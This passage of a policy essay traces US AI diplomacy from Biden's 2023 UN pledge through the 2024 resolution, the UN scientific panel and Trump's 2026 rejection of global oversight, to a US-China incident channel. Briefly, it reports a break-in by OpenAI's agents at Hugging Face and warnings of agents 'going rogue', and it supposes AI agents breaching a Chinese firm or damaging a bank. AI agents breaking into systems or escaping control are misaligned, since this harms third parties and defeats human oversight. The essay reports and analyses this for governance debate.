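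The biggest issue for Nigeria's communications minister, Olatunbosun Tijani, was whether countries like his would get to use AI to lift their economies "on the same pace as the West". He raised it at an event in the New York Public Library, where he also suggested that "even the conversation on governance has been led from the West". Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, saw AI as a chance to narrow gaps that earlier technologies had opened, but only if its development reflected the languages, cultures and histories of the countries left behind.

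Rose Nakasi and her colleagues at Makerere University in Uganda attach a phone to a microscope with a 3D-printed eyepiece and use AI to look for malaria parasites in photographs of blood samples. The system is meant for places with too few pathologists. Google's charitable arm had recently given the laboratory $1.5 million. Rules on safe release might stop a faulty version of such a tool, but they would not fund a good one or get it to a rural clinic.

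By 21 July, Washington had consulted 20 governments on the voluntary commitments, including developing countries such as Nigeria, Chile and the United Arab Emirates, according to the fact sheet held by AGORA. Twelve of the 20 raised AI in the general debate, according to Digital Watch Observatory's list: Britain, Canada, Chile, Germany, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea. The other eight were Australia, Brazil, France, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

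These consultations make it harder to argue that the United States consulted only rich allies, but they don't refute Tijani. Only two of the 20 governments were African, and neither fact sheet reports what the governments said or whether the text changed as a result. Nearly all the companies that made the pledges were American, and their pledge to develop AI for problems such as cancer included no promise about who would have access to it.

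Russia, like China, was not on the list. In July the administration had said it would build an international framework for AI with "allies and partners", and the same phrase appeared on 12 September in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). A week later Biden offered to work with competitors as well. This was a real change in language, but it came after the companies and 20 other governments had discussed the pledges without Beijing.

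## US cooperation on AI at the UN and with China since 2023

The Biden administration carried out the UN part of the promise first. On 21 March 2024, six months after the speech, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States had drafted. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, according to the White House, and China was one of them. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, meaning that no country asked for a vote, though governments can join a consensus while disagreeing with parts of the text.

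### The resolution of March 2024

American diplomats had circulated a draft in mid-December. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the UN, called the goal of winning over all 193 members "crazily ambitious" in Axios' *U.S. is leading "AI for good" push at UN*. Kenya, Chile and EU countries were early supporters, and she personally approached the Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun. The United States took the text to the General Assembly rather than the smaller Security Council to involve countries beyond the major powers. The timing was awkward because the Assembly had just voted overwhelmingly for a ceasefire in Gaza, with the United States in a tiny minority.

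In the final text, the Assembly encouraged governments to protect privacy, to keep AI from making discrimination worse, and to help developing countries gain access to the technology. It also encouraged testing AI systems for risks before deployment, which is close to Biden's phrase "safe before they are released to the public". It called on governments to avoid or stop using AI systems that can't be operated in compliance with international human rights law.

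The resolution's request about human rights law sets a standard, which Biden's line about "weapons of oppression" did not. But each government judges its own compliance, so China could co-sponsor the resolution without changing anything in Xinjiang.

The General Assembly resolution covers only AI "in the non-military domain", so it excludes an army's targeting software. It created no inspectors, reporting requirements or penalties. A General Assembly resolution on such a matter can only recommend, although Axios wrote that under the draft governments "would be bound" to support certain kinds of oversight. In a White House statement, Vice President Kamala Harris called the text a historic step toward "clear international norms", but the administration also described it, more accurately, as "a baseline set of principles".

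The United States dealt with military AI in a separate, non-binding political declaration, which China did not join. The two countries cooperated a little longer at the UN. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. It passed by consensus, with American support.

### Biden's last speech to the General Assembly

On 24 September 2024, Biden told the Assembly that this work was "just the tip of the iceberg" and that managing AI would take much more. His passage on AI was about twice as long as the one in 2023. He named deepfakes, disinformation, novel pathogens and bioweapons as dangers, whereas the year before he had warned of "enormous peril" without defining it. He also said AI should narrow digital divides, which he had not mentioned in 2023.

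In 2024, Biden returned to the theme of oppression, saying that AI should "uplift and empower everyday people" and not "give dictators more powerful shackles" on the human spirit. He had not said in 2023 who might use AI as a weapon. Now he named dictators, but he proposed no rule against such use. He raised the issue as one of two questions for the international community, along with how to govern AI.

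He did not repeat his offer to work on AI with competitors. When he spoke about China, he described cooperation against synthetic drugs and listed "protecting our most advanced technologies so they cannot be used against us" among the matters on which the United States would not yield. His government had tightened its restrictions on selling AI chips to China in October 2023, four weeks after he made the offer. The restrictions gave Beijing a reason to doubt the offer, although the two policies can coexist, as arms control and an arms race did during the Cold War.

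### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The advisory body that Guterres had promised in 2023 delivered its final report in September 2024. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the body recommended a scientific panel on AI, like those on climate change and atomic radiation, and a recurring policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's work. UN members committed to both that month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations on the details, and the General Assembly approved both by consensus in August 2025.

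The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess existing research and report on it each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and others, and the first is due in Geneva in 2026. Its subjects include safety, the lack of AI capacity in poorer countries, and how to make national rules compatible. Neither can inspect a company, set a binding standard or stop a model's release, and both exclude military uses.

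Governments chose a panel that assesses evidence, the weakest of the three models Guterres had mentioned in 2023. Spain had offered that year to host an international AI agency, but the talks it later led did not create one. CSIS described the result as a "minimum common denominator" and pointed to a dispute over who should control the panel. Many Western governments wanted independent experts chosen on merit, while many developing countries stressed the right of states to shape the panel.

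On the eve of the 2026 general debate, the panel issued a brief on the loss of human control over AI, based on the Hugging Face incident, the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The Associated Press report *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) described the brief as warning of a "slight but real potential" of catastrophic and irreversible harm. The panel was still useful because it could give every government a public account of an accident at an American company, though it had no power to make that company change anything.

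### The American rejection of international oversight

The United States turned against this work under Trump. In February 2025 China signed the non-binding declaration of an AI summit in Paris, but the United States declined to. On 24 September 2025, the day before the Global Dialogue's launch, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS found that the United States was the only country to push back and that it did not attend the launch, although Microsoft and Meta took part.

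Trump was willing to have the UN use AI, though not govern it. In his General Assembly speech the day before Kratsios spoke, he proposed an AI system for verifying the ban on biological weapons and said he hoped the UN would help.

CSIS traced the administration's reasons to its AI Action Plan of July 2025 and to Kratsios's speech:

- International bodies tend to favour "burdensome regulations", which would slow American companies in their race with China.
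- They promote "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence in them.
- American standards will spread anyway if other countries buy American chips, models and cloud services.
- Fear of existential risk from AI is an "ideological fixation".

The argument about Chinese influence is the hardest to reconcile with the policy. If Beijing is gaining ground in these bodies, American absence helps it, and CSIS warned of a "leadership vacuum" that China appeared ready to fill. The administration could answer that UN rules would in practice restrain American companies more than Chinese ones, because American companies build the leading models and work in a country with independent courts. That is a serious reason to refuse bad rules, but a much weaker reason to avoid a panel that writes reports and a meeting that writes no rules.

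Trump went further in his speech to the general debate on 22 September 2026. He said the United States "totally rejects" a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, and he announced that AI would now officially be called "super intelligence". The term usually means a machine far more capable than people, but Trump uses it for all AI. China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes him as adding, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in". According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he also said the Justice Department would watch the technology closely, and that he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution".

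His main argument against the warnings was that the people who had said global warming would kill everyone in 12 years were now saying the same of AI. Borenstein pointed out that the 2018 UN report behind the 12-year figure estimated when warming would pass 1.5 degrees Celsius, and did not predict that everyone would die. Even a climate forecast that had failed would be little reason to dismiss the warnings about AI, which are based partly on an attack that had already happened.

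Trump rejected control of AI by anyone outside the United States, but he did not object to government control as such. His administration had forced two Anthropic models off the market in June. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. Trump then called the existential threat a "hoax" and said he already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, as Roytburg reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026).

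### What Guterres and other leaders wanted in 2026

No leader appears to have answered Trump directly. Guterres had spoken less than an hour before him and warned of AI agents "going rogue". He said the danger was "technology without accountability". He wanted the leading countries to share information about new safety risks, and he proposed a multilateral framework with independent oversight to manage them. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, also spoke before Trump and accused a handful of technology companies of bypassing the UN and its panel.

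Leaders who spoke after Trump ignored his new name for the technology. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said that people "can and should be in the driver's seat", restating Biden's point about governing AI. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted governments to be able to audit models themselves. At a side event, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a single set of global principles and standards.

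Before the debate, over 20 national leaders, most of them from Europe, called for binding safety rules for the most advanced systems. Roytburg reported that neither the United States nor China supported the call. China tends to back broad participation and shared norms at the UN, but in this case it did not support binding duties that would have applied to its own developers.

The American companies' views were closer to Guterres's than to Trump's. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were due to brief the Security Council the next day, at a session France had organised on malicious use of AI and loss of control over it. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the University of Chicago's computer science department, told Borenstein that Guterres had turned the issue into a science-fiction film and Trump had turned it into a non-issue. Hoffmann thought the useful debate was about which mechanisms would give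 people adequate control over powerful systems. His criticism fits Trump better than Guterres, who had proposed a mechanism, though only in outline.

### Talks with China

In November 2023, two months after Biden offered at the UN to work with competitors on AI, he and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their officials would discuss the technology's risks. The officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two governments issued no joint statement. They held no second round of talks before Biden left office. In Lima in November 2024, however, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

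Under Trump, the US and China resumed discussing AI through trade talks. China's commerce ministry said in September 2026 that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had already discussed AI in Geneva, so this was the first dialogue only within the trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used those consultations to press for a channel for AI emergencies, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

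Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and both governments had published what they agreed by the next day. The American text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), has almost the same sentences as the seventh item on its list, but with "AI" in place of "SI".

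These are matching announcements, not a treaty, and they leave the main terms open. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel and what information each side would give. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese firm's systems during a test, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that this was an accident and not an attack, which could matter a great deal in the first hours. The published wording does not require Washington to do so.

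China wanted the talks to go further. In October its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump rejected this at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, where he again opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes's *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

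Accounts of Trump's meeting with Xi that day differ. In Xinhua's Russian-language report, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi says the two countries should prevent AI risks and always keep AI under human control. The report presents this as his view, not as a joint commitment. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

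| Meeting | Subject | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| California, November 2023 | Official talks on AI risks | Written accounts by both governments |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts by both governments |
| State visit, September 2026 | AI Dialogue and incident channel | Matching texts from both governments |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI always under human control | Xi's statement, in Chinese state media |
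| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's account |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's account |

Bessent's version covers far more than the Lima statement but is looser, because an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds is "involved" in the decision without controlling it.

### How much of Biden's promise Trump reversed

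Trump has reversed Biden's promise to work through the UN and, as his refusal in Paris showed, most of the promise about "other international bodies". He has kept the promise to work with competitors and has gone further than Biden, who left office without a channel for AI incidents. Rivalry limits what the talks can achieve, as it did under Biden. AI chips and export controls were still in dispute at Shenzhen, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

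There is a reasonable case for putting cooperation with China first, because American and Chinese companies build the most powerful models and two governments can handle an emergency faster than 193 can. Writing about the UN, CSIS argued that meaningful global governance of AI is difficult without the country that leads in the technology. But a bilateral channel leaves out every other country, so if an AI agent damaged a bank in Nigeria or Brazil, neither Washington nor Beijing would have promised to tell the government there.

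The September 2026 texts also omit Biden's concern about oppression. His resolution put human rights at the centre of AI policy, and in Geneva his officials raised China's misuse of the technology. The 2026 texts mention only "risks and benefits" and incidents, and a government that uses AI to watch its own citizens would not regard that as an incident to report.
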